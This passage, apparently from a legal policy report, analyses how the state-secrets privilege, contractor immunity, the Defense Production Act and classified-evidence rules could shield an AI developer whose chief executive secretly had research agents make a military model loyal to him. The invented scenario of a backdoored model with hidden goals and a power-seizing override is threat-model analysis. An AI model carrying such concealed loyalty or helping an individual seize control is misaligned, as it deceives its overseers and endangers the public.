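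How much classification protects the chief executive depends on who is trying to act. The company's board could check the leaked logs against its own systems without the government's help. A prosecutor could demand the same company records, although classified evidence might complicate a trial. State complicity would be much harder to establish, because the best evidence would be in files controlled by the officials under suspicion or their colleagues. Outsiders might learn the truth only if someone inside the government risked prison to leak those files too.

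## When does the state-secrets privilege end a lawsuit against a company?

A lawsuit could reveal some of what the government keeps classified. People who sue a company can demand its documents and question its executives under oath without a prosecutor's permission. In the invented case, investors might sue the developer for misleading them, and customers might sue over the models they bought. The government can claim the state-secrets privilege over some of the evidence. The suit normally continues without that evidence, but sometimes the judge dismisses the case.

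### Suits about secret agreements

An older rule, the Totten bar, ends a suit before anyone argues about evidence. It comes from *Totten v. United States* (1876), in which the estate of a Civil War spy sued the government for unpaid wages. The Supreme Court refused to hear the claim because a trial would have revealed a contract that both sides were supposed to keep secret. In 1981 the Court applied the rule to campaigners who wanted the Navy to study the environmental effects of a site in Hawaii, because the Navy could neither admit nor deny that it planned to store nuclear weapons there. In 2005 it turned away two former Cold War spies for the same reason as in *Totten*.

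The bar applies when the very subject of a suit is a state secret. Judges disagree about whether it can protect a company from suits by outsiders. In 2010 five judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, wrote that courts had never used it in such a suit against a private company. The six judges in the majority thought it might cover a claim that a company had secretly conspired with the government.

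In the invented case, the investors have made no secret agreement with anyone, and the Pentagon has announced which developers supply its classified networks. The Totten bar would therefore probably not block a suit over what the developer told its investors, but it might block one that depended on proving a secret deal between the chief executive and an intelligence agency.

### How the government removes evidence

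The leading case on the privilege is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, so the judge treated negligence as proved and ruled for the widows.

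The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and upheld the privilege without reading the report, because it saw a reasonable danger that the report would mention the equipment. But the Court didn't end the suit. Nothing suggested the equipment had caused the crash, so the widows could still try to prove negligence by questioning the surviving crew, whom the Air Force had offered to produce.

Under *Reynolds*, only the government can claim or waive the privilege. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. A judge then decides whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security, and a classification marking doesn't settle that question. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But once the judge accepts that secrets are at stake, the evidence is excluded no matter how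 much the other side needs it.

The judge must then decide whether the case can go on. The Ninth Circuit's *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) lists three grounds for ending it:

- The people suing can't prove their claim without the secret evidence.
- The defendant needs that evidence for a valid defence.
- Secret and public facts are so entangled that a trial would be too likely to reveal the secrets.

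The accident report, which became public after it was declassified in 1996, described the Air Force's negligence but gave no details of the secret equipment. The Ninth Circuit's *Yassir Fazaga v. FBI* (2024) concludes that the government had misled the Supreme Court about what the report contained. In 2005, another appeals court had refused to reopen the case because the Air Force might honestly have feared revealing how the B-29 worked. Either way, the justices could have learned by reading the report that it did not describe the equipment.

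Since 2009, Justice Department policy has barred the department's lawyers from defending a privilege claim made to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. The department said in October 2025 that it was still applying the policy. Like the similar rule on classification, the policy relies on officials to police their own administration.

### The company that planned CIA flights

*Jeppesen* is the closest precedent for a suit against a developer, because the government intervened in a case against a private company and had it dismissed. After the September 11 attacks, the CIA secretly moved terrorism suspects between countries for detention and interrogation, a practice called extraordinary rendition. In 2007 five men who said they had been tortured as a result sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that planned flights. They alleged that Jeppesen had arranged the flights that carried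 them, falsified flight plans to hide the flights from scrutiny in Europe, and knew or should have known what would happen to the passengers.

The plaintiffs suing Jeppesen already had a lot of evidence. Their lawyers filed about 1,800 pages of public material. Sean Belcher, a former employee, swore that a Jeppesen director had told him the company did "all the extraordinary rendition flights" and that the flights paid very well. The president had publicly acknowledged the rendition programme.

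Jeppesen never had to answer the complaint. The government first asked to join the case and have it dismissed, and CIA director Michael Hayden signed two declarations, one public and one for the judges alone. A district judge dismissed the suit. Three appeals judges revived it in 2009, but a larger panel of the same court ended it in September 2010 by six votes to five. By then Barack Obama was president, and his administration had reviewed the claim of privilege and kept it.

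The majority agreed that the programme's existence was no longer secret and that the privilege did not cover the public documents. They even assumed the men could prove their whole case from those documents. They still dismissed the case because almost anything Jeppesen said in its defence would risk revealing how the CIA did or didn't conduct covert operations. They thought no protective order could remove that risk, since nobody can predict what will come out when lawyers question witnesses.

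The five dissenters replied that nobody knew what Jeppesen's defence would be, because the company hadn't offered one. They argued that the privilege removes particular evidence but does not stop people from proving the same fact by other means. Jeppesen could have answered the allegations that raised no secrets and declined to answer the rest. A judge would then have known which secrets mattered. The dissenters seem right that this would have led to a more accurate decision. But waiting is risky if the judge is wrong about what a witness might let slip, because a court can't make a disclosed fact secret again.

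The majority recognised that officials accused of serious wrongdoing might claim the privilege to protect themselves or their associates. They wrote that such cases call for extra scepticism, but after reading the classified declarations they were satisfied that the government had legitimate reasons. They also suggested other remedies, including compensation from the government and an investigation by Congress. The dissenters objected that relying on government compensation would leave the executive to judge its own errors, and state complicity in the invented case would create the same problem.

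In *Jeppesen*, however, the men accused the company of doing what the CIA wanted, so describing its conduct also meant describing a CIA operation. A chief executive who makes a military model loyal to himself is, by contrast, betraying the military, and witnesses could describe much of that betrayal without mentioning what the military does with the model. If the investors also alleged that defence officials had approved the order, their suit would be much more like *Jeppesen*.

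The government does not always succeed when it enters a suit against a company. In 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss a case accusing AT&T of helping the NSA monitor the company's customers, but the case ended after Congress gave telephone companies immunity.

### Secrets that everyone has read about

The invented case begins with a newspaper story, so it matters whether the government can still claim privilege over facts that readers already know. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) that it sometimes can. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted testimony from James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, two former CIA contractors who had helped design the agency's interrogation programme. The testimony was for prosecutors in Poland, who were investigating whether Polish officials had been complicit in his detention at a secret CIA site there.

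The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA site was in Poland. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report United States v. Zubaydah 20-827*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the location was therefore no longer secret, and that private contractors could not confirm it on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It accepted that testimony from the two contractors could harm national security even if the information was already public, CBS News reported. Foreign intelligence services cooperate with the CIA partly because they trust it not to confirm what they did, and the Court thought that confirmation from the contractors would amount to confirmation from the CIA.

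The justices disagreed about how much the privilege should block. Elena Kagan would have protected the location but let Zubaydah seek unclassified information about his treatment, according to Medill on the Hill's *Supreme Court Rules Government Can Withhold Information About Alleged CIA Black Site* (2022). Neil Gorsuch, who dissented, pointed out that the CIA had let Mitchell publish a book in 2016 about the interrogations.

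Two torture survivors and the family of a man who died had earlier sued Mitchell and Jessen for damages in *Salim v. Mitchell*. According to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Allows U.S. Government to Hide Details of U.S. Torture*, both men gave depositions and the parties settled shortly before trial. That suit concerned the two men's treatment of prisoners, whereas Zubaydah's request would have helped a foreign prosecutor establish where the CIA had operated. People suing an AI developer should therefore ask about the company's conduct and avoid the military's operations where possible.

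The government could still use *Zubaydah* against the plaintiffs. If engineers who worked on the military model confirmed that the leaked logs were genuine, the government might argue that they were confirming a weakness in a system soldiers were using. That could be a good argument while the model was in service, but it would be much weaker after the military replaced the model, so a judge might postpone some of the testimony instead of dismissing the suit.

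### A defence that nobody can check

A case can also end because the defendant needs secret evidence to defend itself. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a man claimed that the FBI had refused to hire him because of his father's political activities. The judges read the FBI's secret explanation and learned that the real reason was different. A jury that couldn't see this evidence might have believed the claim, so the judges ended the case. This seems fair, because the judges knew that the defence was true. The right decision is less clear when secret evidence might support a defence but nobody has checked.

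When the state-secrets privilege prevents a court from testing a defence, the court may decide that it can't fairly rule on either side's claim, as the Supreme Court did in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft because the contractors were failing to deliver, and it demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors replied that the Navy had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. Because the privilege kept that knowledge out of court, the justices left the money with the contractors.

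The government can therefore lose a case because of the privilege. If the Pentagon sued the developer to recover its payments, and the developer's defence depended on classified dealings, a judge might refuse to decide and leave the developer with the money. But the Court based its ruling on what parties to a secret contract should expect, so the ruling does not clearly apply to investors who never signed one.

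*Fazaga* raises the same problem for people outside the government. In 2011 three Muslim men in Southern California sued the FBI, alleging that it had used an informant, Craig Monteilh, to spy on Muslims because of their religion. The government said it couldn't defend itself fully without revealing whom it had investigated and why. A district judge dismissed most of the claims. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that a surveillance law had not replaced the state-secrets privilege, but it did not decide when the privilege justifies dismissal. The Constitutional Accountability Center notes that the Court also left open whether the privilege comes partly from the Constitution. If it does, that could limit how far Congress can reform it.

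In December 2024, the Ninth Circuit tried to settle when a judge could dismiss a case on this ground. It ruled that the secret evidence must actually prove the defence. The judge would have to examine that evidence in private and weigh it against whatever the plaintiffs could offer.

The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed in October 2025, argued that this defeated the purpose of the privilege, which is to keep secrets out of litigation altogether. The department argued that even a private reading by a judge creates some risk, and that the government might have to pay to settle baseless claims to avoid it. The department also objected that Monteilh, the main witness against the FBI, had recanted and now called his earlier statements "50-60% lies".

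On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Yassir Fazaga* and sent the case back so the district court could reconsider it in light of recent developments. The justices again left undecided when a defendant's need for privileged evidence justifies dismissing a case. The D.C. Circuit has required proof of a valid defence since 2007. In 2023, the appeals court in Boston took the broader view that a judge should dismiss a case if the defendant can't properly defend itself without privileged evidence.

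This disagreement could decide a suit against the developer. Suppose the company told the court that defence officials had asked for the behaviour described in the logs, and the government then claimed privilege over all its dealings with the company. The judge might end the suit under the broader view without finding out whether the company's story was true, but the stricter test would require the judge to check, so a false story would not end the suit.

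Software disputes can also end after the government invokes secrecy. Lidgett (2026) reported in August for Law360 that the federal government had escaped a suit over object-based identification software after invoking a privilege related to national security. The suit alleged patent and copyright infringement. The government was the defendant, so the case is only indirect evidence about suits against companies. But it suggests that a case can end despite a private owner's commercial interest in the software.

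### Suing the developer

The developer in the invented case couldn't claim the privilege itself. Its lawyers could ask the Pentagon for help, and they could choose a defence that brought military secrets into the case. But if no department head made a formal claim, the company would have to answer the suit, although its staff couldn't disclose classified details without permission. A department head who made the claim would take personal responsibility for it and would have to persuade a judge.

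How much the privilege could block would depend on what the investors or customers tried to prove.

| Claim | Evidence from outside the government | What the privilege might remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company lied to investors about its control over its models | Public statements, company logs, emails, testimony from uncleared staff | Results of the military's own tests |
| The chief executive used company resources for private ends | Instructions to the research agents, computing records, board papers | Evidence about whether officials approved the work |
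| A commercial model carried the secret loyalty | The model's weights, its training data, tests by experts | Details that the commercial model shares with a classified system |
| The company conspired with defence officials | The leaked message that mentions them | Most of the evidence, and possibly the whole claim |

The investors' best claim would be that the chief executive misused the company. Giving the order could itself breach his duty to the company, so they would not have to show that the military model was disloyal. The order went from an executive to the company's own research agents, so the main evidence should be in company files. To keep that evidence out of court, the government would have to explain why confirming a private demand for loyalty would harm national security. It could more easily justify redacting technical details of the military model.

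Customers would face a different difficulty, because the leaked order concerned the next military model and the commercial one might have no hidden goals. If they had enough evidence to bring a claim, they could ask the judge to let experts inspect the commercial model's weights and training data under a protective order. Auditors have needed that kind of access to find hidden goals. The government would have little reason to object unless the two models shared classified features.

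To avoid dismissal, investors might have to leave the officials out of their suit. They could then win damages from the chief executive, or a settlement that removed him, without finding out who in government had known. Such a suit also wouldn't take the model off the military network.

Even an unsuccessful claim of privilege could take years to resolve. The men who sued Jeppesen spent more than three years in court without getting an answer to their complaint. The *Fazaga* plaintiffs sued in 2011, and 15 years later the Supreme Court sent their case back towards the trial court.

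## Can a company escape liability because the government approved what it did?

If the logs do reach a courtroom, the developer may argue that it was only doing what the government wanted. Contractor immunity protects a company from liability for doing what the government lawfully told it to do. A court that accepted this argument could free the company from paying anything, however strong the evidence about its conduct. In the invented case, the argument would depend on what defence officials had asked for.

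### Dikes and a helicopter hatch

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the redirected current washed away about 95 acres of the Yearsley family's farmland. The Court ruled that the company owed the family nothing because Congress had the power to improve the river, officials had validly passed that authority to the company, and the company had done only what they directed. The family could seek compensation from the government instead.

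A contractor loses this protection if it goes beyond its instructions, or if the officials had no power to give them. The second condition goes back at least to 1804, when the Court made a navy captain pay damages for seizing a Danish ship on the navy secretary's orders. The captain had acted in good faith, but the orders went further than the law allowed.

Military equipment has its own version of the rule. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash off the Virginia coast, and his family's side argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The military's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) protects a manufacturer from such a claim under state law on three conditions:

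- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment matched them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

A developer might meet these conditions if someone sued over behaviour that the military had specified. If the Pentagon specified in detail which orders a model must never refuse, and someone was harmed because the model obeyed one, the case would be a lot like the one over the hatch. But no ordinary specification requires a model to be loyal to the supplier's chief executive, and an executive who hid that loyalty would also have failed to warn anyone about it.

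### What the Supreme Court decided in 2026

GEO Group runs an immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado. In 2014 a former detainee, Alejandro Menocal, sued over two of its work policies. One made detainees clean common areas without pay and punished refusal with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. GEO replied that the immigration agency had authorised both policies, but in 2022 a district judge found no instruction in the contract to adopt them. GEO appealed immediately instead of going to trial.

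On February 25, 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that GEO could not appeal the rejection of its *Yearsley* argument until after trial. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, treats *Yearsley* as a defence that a company uses to show it acted lawfully. A true immunity would spare the company a trial even if it had broken the law, so the name "contractor immunity" is slightly misleading. GEO's appeal delayed the trial for more than three years. A developer that loses the same argument before trial must now go through the trial before it can appeal.

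Two months later, the justices dealt with conduct outside a contractor's instructions. In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. He worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a contractor that the Army required to hire Afghans. The Army had approved him although it knew about his past with the Taliban. But Army investigators put most of the blame on Fluor, which had let him walk around the base unescorted and borrow tools he didn't need for his job. He built the bomb with them. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted Nayeb and was left permanently disabled, sued Fluor for negligence.

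Lower courts threw out Hencely's suit, reasoning that state law does not apply to combat operations under military command, even if a contractor disobeyed the military. The government also supported Fluor. The Supreme Court revived the suit by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did.

The majority borrowed an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The maker can't use that order as a defense for leaving out a safety feature. A contract for an AI model may well be closer to the air conditioner than to the hatch, because an agency can say what the model should do without saying how to train it.

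Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the Constitution's grant of war powers to the federal government ruled out the suit. He expected Fluor to defend itself by attacking the Army's decision to let Nayeb onto the base, so a jury might end up judging commanders. A developer could similarly argue that the military's own tests should have caught the secret loyalty. Under *Hencely*, the risk that a jury will judge military decisions isn't enough to bar a suit. The ruling is less helpful to plaintiffs where officials knew what a contractor was doing and let it continue, because the justices assumed that Fluor had acted against its instructions.

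### The Abu Ghraib verdict

A case about torture shows how much a contractor may have to prove. In 2003 the government hired CACI, a Virginia company, to supply interrogators for Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Three former prisoners sued CACI in 2008, accusing its staff of conspiring with military police to abuse detainees so that they would talk more readily. The first jury couldn't agree, but in November 2024 a second jury ordered CACI to pay each man $14 million, or $42 million in all.

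On March 12, 2026, the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*. CACI had argued that it followed its contract and that the government never accused it of breaking the terms. Two of the three judges required CACI to prove that the government had authorised the specific acts at issue. Showing that the acts fell within the contract's general subject wasn't enough. The judges cited a 2019 ruling about KeyPoint, a contractor that had lost personal data in a breach. KeyPoint couldn't rely on its work for the government as a defence, because the government had never told it to build a system with security flaws.

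CACI nevertheless avoided paying. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts can't create new claims for violations of international norms under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law the Iraqis sued under. *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) explains that the Iraqis argued their claims resembled piracy, which the statute may still cover. On August 28 the Fourth Circuit rejected that argument, vacated its March opinion and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case.

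The August ruling has nothing to do with government approval. Investors suing an AI developer over its statements or its use of company money wouldn't need the 1789 law, so they wouldn't face the same problem. They couldn't cite the March opinion as binding precedent, but *Hencely*, decided between the two rulings, rests on much the same idea. The length of the case is more discouraging. The men had defeated more than 20 motions to dismiss before they lost, according to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them.

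### Orders under the Defense Production Act

A company might get stronger protection from a statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers to direct industry for national defence, including by making companies put government orders first. Section 4557 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code frees anyone from damages or penalties for acts "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid.

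That last part goes further than *Yearsley*. *Yearsley* doesn't protect a contractor if the official had no power to give the instruction, whereas a company that obeys an invalid order under the Act can still escape liability. A complicit official might therefore try to issue a request to the developer as an order under the Act.

The company would still have to show that it was complying. An order to deliver a model by a certain date wouldn't cover a hidden goal that the chief executive added, although the company might argue that the word "indirectly" covers it. If an order openly demanded loyalty to a private person, a judge could decide that it wasn't issued under the Act. The section also mentions only damages and penalties, so a court might still order the company to hand over its training records or stop supplying the model.

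The Act has two other limits that matter less here. It generally gives no immunity from antitrust law, and it doesn't make the government repay a company that loses or settles a lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected a claim for such repayment in 1996 from two makers of Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam.

The liability rule is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the Act's other powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them by five years. If those powers lapsed, officials couldn't use them to issue new orders, but a company could still use the liability rule to defend what it had done to comply with an old one.

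### How Congress protected the telephone companies

Congress can also protect a company after the press has reported what it did. On December 16, 2005, the New York Times reported that President George W. Bush had let the NSA monitor some of Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Bush confirmed the programme the next day. On January 31, 2006, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers. Mark Klein, a retired technician, provided documents about a room in San Francisco where, he said, AT&T copied internet traffic for the NSA.

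When customers sued AT&T over its alleged help with government surveillance, the law protected a telephone company that had a court order or a written certification, from the attorney general or certain other officials, that no warrant was needed. AT&T argued that it had immunity for helping the government, and the government claimed the state-secrets privilege. On July 20, 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, on either ground. He didn't think a reasonable company could have believed that surveillance on the scale the customers alleged was legal.

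AT&T and the government appealed, and the administration asked Congress for help. In October 2007 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that companies had received regular letters stating that the president had authorised the programme. All but one added that the attorney general had found it lawful. The exception, which covered less than 60 days, cited the opinion of the president's own counsel instead. The committee concluded that the companies had acted in good faith and couldn't defend themselves properly while the government kept the letters secret.

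The FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on July 10, 2008, required judges to dismiss a suit against a company if the attorney general certified that one of several conditions applied. For the Bush programme, the company only needed to have received a written request saying that the president had authorised the activity and that officials had determined it was lawful. The attorney general could also certify that the company hadn't helped at all. A judge had to check that substantial evidence supported the certification, but could do so in private, and the attorney general could keep secret which condition applied.

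Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification on September 19, 2008. Walker dismissed the case against AT&T and dozens of similar suits on June 3, 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity on December 29, 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeal on October 9, 2012, almost seven years after the newspaper story.

A fair argument for the law was that a company can't easily investigate a secret programme when it gets a letter from the attorney general, and may refuse to help in a real emergency if it expects to be sued. But companies with the right paperwork already had a defence, and the new law let companies avoid any ruling on whether the surveillance was legal. Judges had to ask what officials had told the companies, but didn't have to decide whether it was true.

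Congress would find it harder to protect the developer in the invented case than the telephone companies, which had helped with a programme that the president publicly defended as a way to stop terrorists. The developer's chief executive wanted the army's model to obey him personally, so it would be hard to present him as a patriotic contractor. But a bill could protect any AI company that had received a written assurance about classified work, without mentioning him, and complicit officials could have given him such an assurance.

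### When the charge is a crime

Criminal defendants sometimes argue that they honestly thought the government had approved what they did. On May 17, 1976, the D.C. Circuit reached opposite results on this argument for participants in the same burglary.

In September 1971, men working for a secret White House unit broke into the Beverly Hills office of Lewis Fielding, a psychiatrist. They were looking for his files on Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two of the burglars, Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martínez, had worked for the CIA. E. Howard Hunt, who worked for the White House and had been Barker's superior at the CIA, recruited them and told them the job concerned national security.

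A jury convicted Barker and Martínez of conspiring to violate Fielding's rights, but the appeals court overturned the convictions by two votes to one. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Malcolm Wilkey thought the men might have a defence if the facts made it reasonable to believe Hunt had authority and a plausible legal theory supported that belief. Robert Merhige focused on their reliance on an official's mistaken view of the law. Harold Leventhal dissented because he saw no reason to excuse the men for getting the law wrong.

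John Ehrlichman, one of President Nixon's closest advisers, lost his appeal the same day. He had approved a covert operation to examine Ellsberg's psychiatric files, on the condition that nobody could trace it. He said he had believed it was lawful. The court ruled that neither the president nor the attorney general had specifically authorised the break-in, and that Ehrlichman's mistake about the law was no defence.

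The chief executive would probably be in Ehrlichman's position, since he gave the order and knew whom the loyalty would serve. An engineer who carried out the order might be closer to Barker, especially if the executive had shown them something that looked like Pentagon approval. But research agents did the work in the invented case, so there may be no such engineer. *Barker* is also a weak precedent outside Washington, because several other appeals courts have since ruled that the official must actually have had the power to approve the conduct, not just seemed to have it.

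*Ehrlichman* didn't settle what would have happened if the president had personally approved the search. An executive with a specific presidential order would have a better argument than one with only a contact at the Pentagon, but a president so committed to protecting him could simply pardon him.

### How much would officials have to know?

If nobody in government knew about the loyalty, the developer's defence should fail, because the military asked for a model that served the military and the chief executive secretly ordered something else. He would be in a weaker position than Fluor, which was accused of carelessness rather than of deceiving its client.

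Suppose instead that some officials heard about the order and said nothing. Silence isn't an instruction, so *Yearsley* still wouldn't help much. But the company could argue that it had warned the government, which is one of the conditions in *Boyle*. It might add that the army approved the design by continuing to use the model with that knowledge. The message in the leaked logs that mentions defence officials could therefore help the company in court, even though it made the scandal worse.

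A written request from officials would help the developer far more, especially if it sounded harmless. Officials might, for example, have legitimate reasons to ask for an emergency override that let a few named people, including the chief executive, take control of the model if its normal chain of command failed. If the chief executive then used the override to seize power, the developer could claim that it had built exactly what the military ordered. The investors would have to show that the hidden loyalty went beyond the request, or that the officials had no authority to make the request.

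A challenge to the defence might well succeed on the question of authority. No official can lawfully authorise a private person to take over the government, and *GEO Group* confirms that *Yearsley* doesn't protect a contractor acting under an illegal authorisation. The defence becomes stronger as more officials take part, but *Yearsley* still wouldn't protect a company that followed an openly unlawful request. Complicit officials would be more likely to protect the company by disguising the request, using an order under the Defense Production Act or asking Congress for immunity.

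The company also has to prove the approval it relies on. If the officials deny approving anything, the chief executive may have only one ambiguous message as proof. Officials who admit approving it give investigators evidence against themselves. They could avoid doing either by claiming that the whole exchange is secret, and the judge might then have to decide how to handle a defence that nobody can test.

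## How could the executive branch stop a criminal case?

Officials who didn't want to explain what they had approved could control a criminal case more easily than a civil one. Investors can sue the developer without the government's consent, but only the government can bring a federal criminal charge. The president's appointees run the Justice Department, so a prosecutor who wants to try the developer's chief executive needs them to support the case, or at least tolerate it, until it ends.

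### From the first inquiry to the sentence

The executive branch can end or weaken a federal criminal case at every stage. A case usually begins when FBI agents or an agency's own investigators open an inquiry. If prosecutors think the evidence is strong enough, they ask a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear evidence in private, to approve an indictment. Most cases then end in a guilty plea or a settlement. The rest go to trial, and a judge sentences anyone the jury convicts.

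| Stage | What the executive can do | What might get in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation | Never open one, or close it early | Leaks and staff who object |
| Charge | Decline to seek an indictment | Very little that a court can do |
| Settlement | Accept a fine and promises instead of a trial | A judge's limited power to review some agreements |
| Evidence | Refuse to release secrets that the defence needs | Penalties from the judge, which may themselves end the case |
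| Before or during trial | Ask the judge to dismiss the charges | The judge has to agree |
| Any time after the crime | Pardon the offender | Nothing, for federal crimes |

The executive has the most freedom at the first two stages. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court repeated that the executive has "exclusive authority and absolute discretion" over which crimes to investigate and prosecute. This discretion makes sense because prosecutors can't pursue every crime, and some cases are too weak to justify putting anyone through a trial. But an official who wants to protect a friend can give the same reasons for not pursuing a case.

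The executive can also pause enforcement of an entire law. On February 10, 2025, President Trump did this with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials. *Investors saw less risk in 'corrupt' companies* (Rubenfeld, 2025) describes a study of share prices that day. Listed companies that the government had pursued under the law gained an average of $160 million more in market value than expected, and companies with open investigations gained the most. Enforcement resumed some months later under new guidelines, according to a post by four lawyers on an NYU blog.

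A settlement can look like punishment but leave most of a power grab in place. Under a typical leniency agreement, the company pays a penalty and promises to obey the law, and prosecutors don't take it to trial. Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* counted 17 such agreements in 2024, or 18% of federal criminal enforcement actions against corporations. The developer could sign such an agreement, pay a fine it can afford, and keep its chief executive and its place on the military network.

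### What happens when a trial needs secrets

The state-secrets privilege belongs mainly to civil suits. Criminal trials have their own procedure, which Congress created because of graymail, a defendant's threat to reveal classified information at trial unless the prosecution is dropped. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016), the secrets in such a threat may have little to do with the charges. At other times a defendant really does need them. The *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) lets a judge work out which it is before the trial starts:

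1. Either side can ask for a conference to set a timetable. If the government asks, the judge must issue an order protecting any classified material that it gives the defence.
2. The government hands over the documents the defence is entitled to see. With the judge's permission, it can delete classified details or replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. It can explain its reasons in a statement that only the judge reads.
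3. The defendant gives written notice of any classified information he expects to reveal. If he gives no notice, the judge can bar him from using it.
4. The government can ask for a hearing on whether that information is relevant and admissible. The hearing is private if the attorney general certifies that a public one might reveal secrets, and the judge must give written reasons for each item.
5. If the judge admits an item, the government can again offer a summary or an admission instead. The judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
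6. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can file an affidavit objecting to disclosure. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal the information.
7. The judge must also dismiss the indictment, unless dismissal wouldn't serve the interests of justice. In that case the judge can choose a lesser penalty, such as dropping some counts, striking a witness's testimony or deciding a disputed issue against the government.

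The government can immediately appeal a ruling on classified information, and it can withdraw its objection to disclosure before any penalty takes effect. The Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* says one aim of the process is to inform the government of the national-security "cost" of continuing. A defendant can no longer keep prosecutors guessing about what classified information he'll reveal on the witness stand.

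Secrecy therefore hurts the government more in a criminal trial than in a civil one. The men who sued Jeppesen lost because the government kept its secrets, but prosecutors who withhold secrets may lose a conviction. This is fair to defendants, since nobody should go to prison while the government hides evidence that might clear them. It also discourages exaggerated claims of secrecy, as long as the attorney general wants to win. An attorney general who would rather lose can protect the secret and end the prosecution with one affidavit objecting to disclosure, and the judge can't question whether the objection is justified. So the Act makes it harder for the chief executive to graymail the government into dropping the case, but complicit officials could still end it for him.

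Congress requires the Justice Department to explain in writing any decision not to prosecute because a trial might reveal secrets. The attorney general must report these decisions twice a year to the intelligence committees and to the senior members of both parties on the judiciary committees. An official could avoid both requirements by attributing the decision to weak evidence instead.

### The charges that Oliver North never faced at trial

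The Iran-Contra affair shows what happens when a prosecutor wants a trial and the administration doesn't. In the mid-1980s, officials working for President Ronald Reagan secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. They used some of the profits to supply the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, after Congress had cut off military aid to them. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, ran much of the operation with private businessmen. After the operation became public, a panel of judges appointed Lawrence Walsh, a lawyer from outside the government, as independent counsel in December 1986.

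In March 1988 a grand jury indicted North, his former boss John Poindexter and two businessmen. The main count accused them of conspiring to defraud the United States. Since 1924 the Supreme Court has read this crime to include using deceit to obstruct the government's lawful work. The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Operational Conspiracy* explains that it doesn't require stealing money.

That law might fit the invented case better than the hacking statute, because the chief executive deceived the army about whom its model would serve. But a conspiracy needs at least two people, and he gave his order to AI agents. If no employee helped him, prosecutors might have to name one of the defence officials as the second conspirator, and the government could withhold evidence about those officials more easily than any other evidence.

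The Reagan administration opposed the conspiracy charge from the start. In November 1988 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting North's attempt to have it dismissed. Judge Gerhard Gesell called the filing unprecedented and upheld the charge. On December 12 he ruled that a trial on all the evidence would require the government to disclose the identities of certain countries and foreign leaders. Government agencies had put those identities on what people in the courtroom called the "drop-dead" list of secrets, which the agencies would protect even if the case collapsed.

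Walsh sent Attorney General Richard Thornburgh a collection of press reports and a book to show that the information was already public. He offered to meet the intelligence chiefs, but they met at the White House without him on December 21 and refused to release the information. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, Walsh then gave up the conspiracy charge and a related theft charge, and in return the departments of Justice and State tacitly agreed not to block disclosure of some country names that he needed for the remaining charges. Gesell dismissed the two counts on January 13, 1989.

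North's own tactics contributed to this result. The disputed material included intelligence reports that might have exposed a source. Walsh was willing to do without them, but North said he needed them for his defence. North and the administration didn't have to coordinate, because his demands and its refusal were enough to end the charge.

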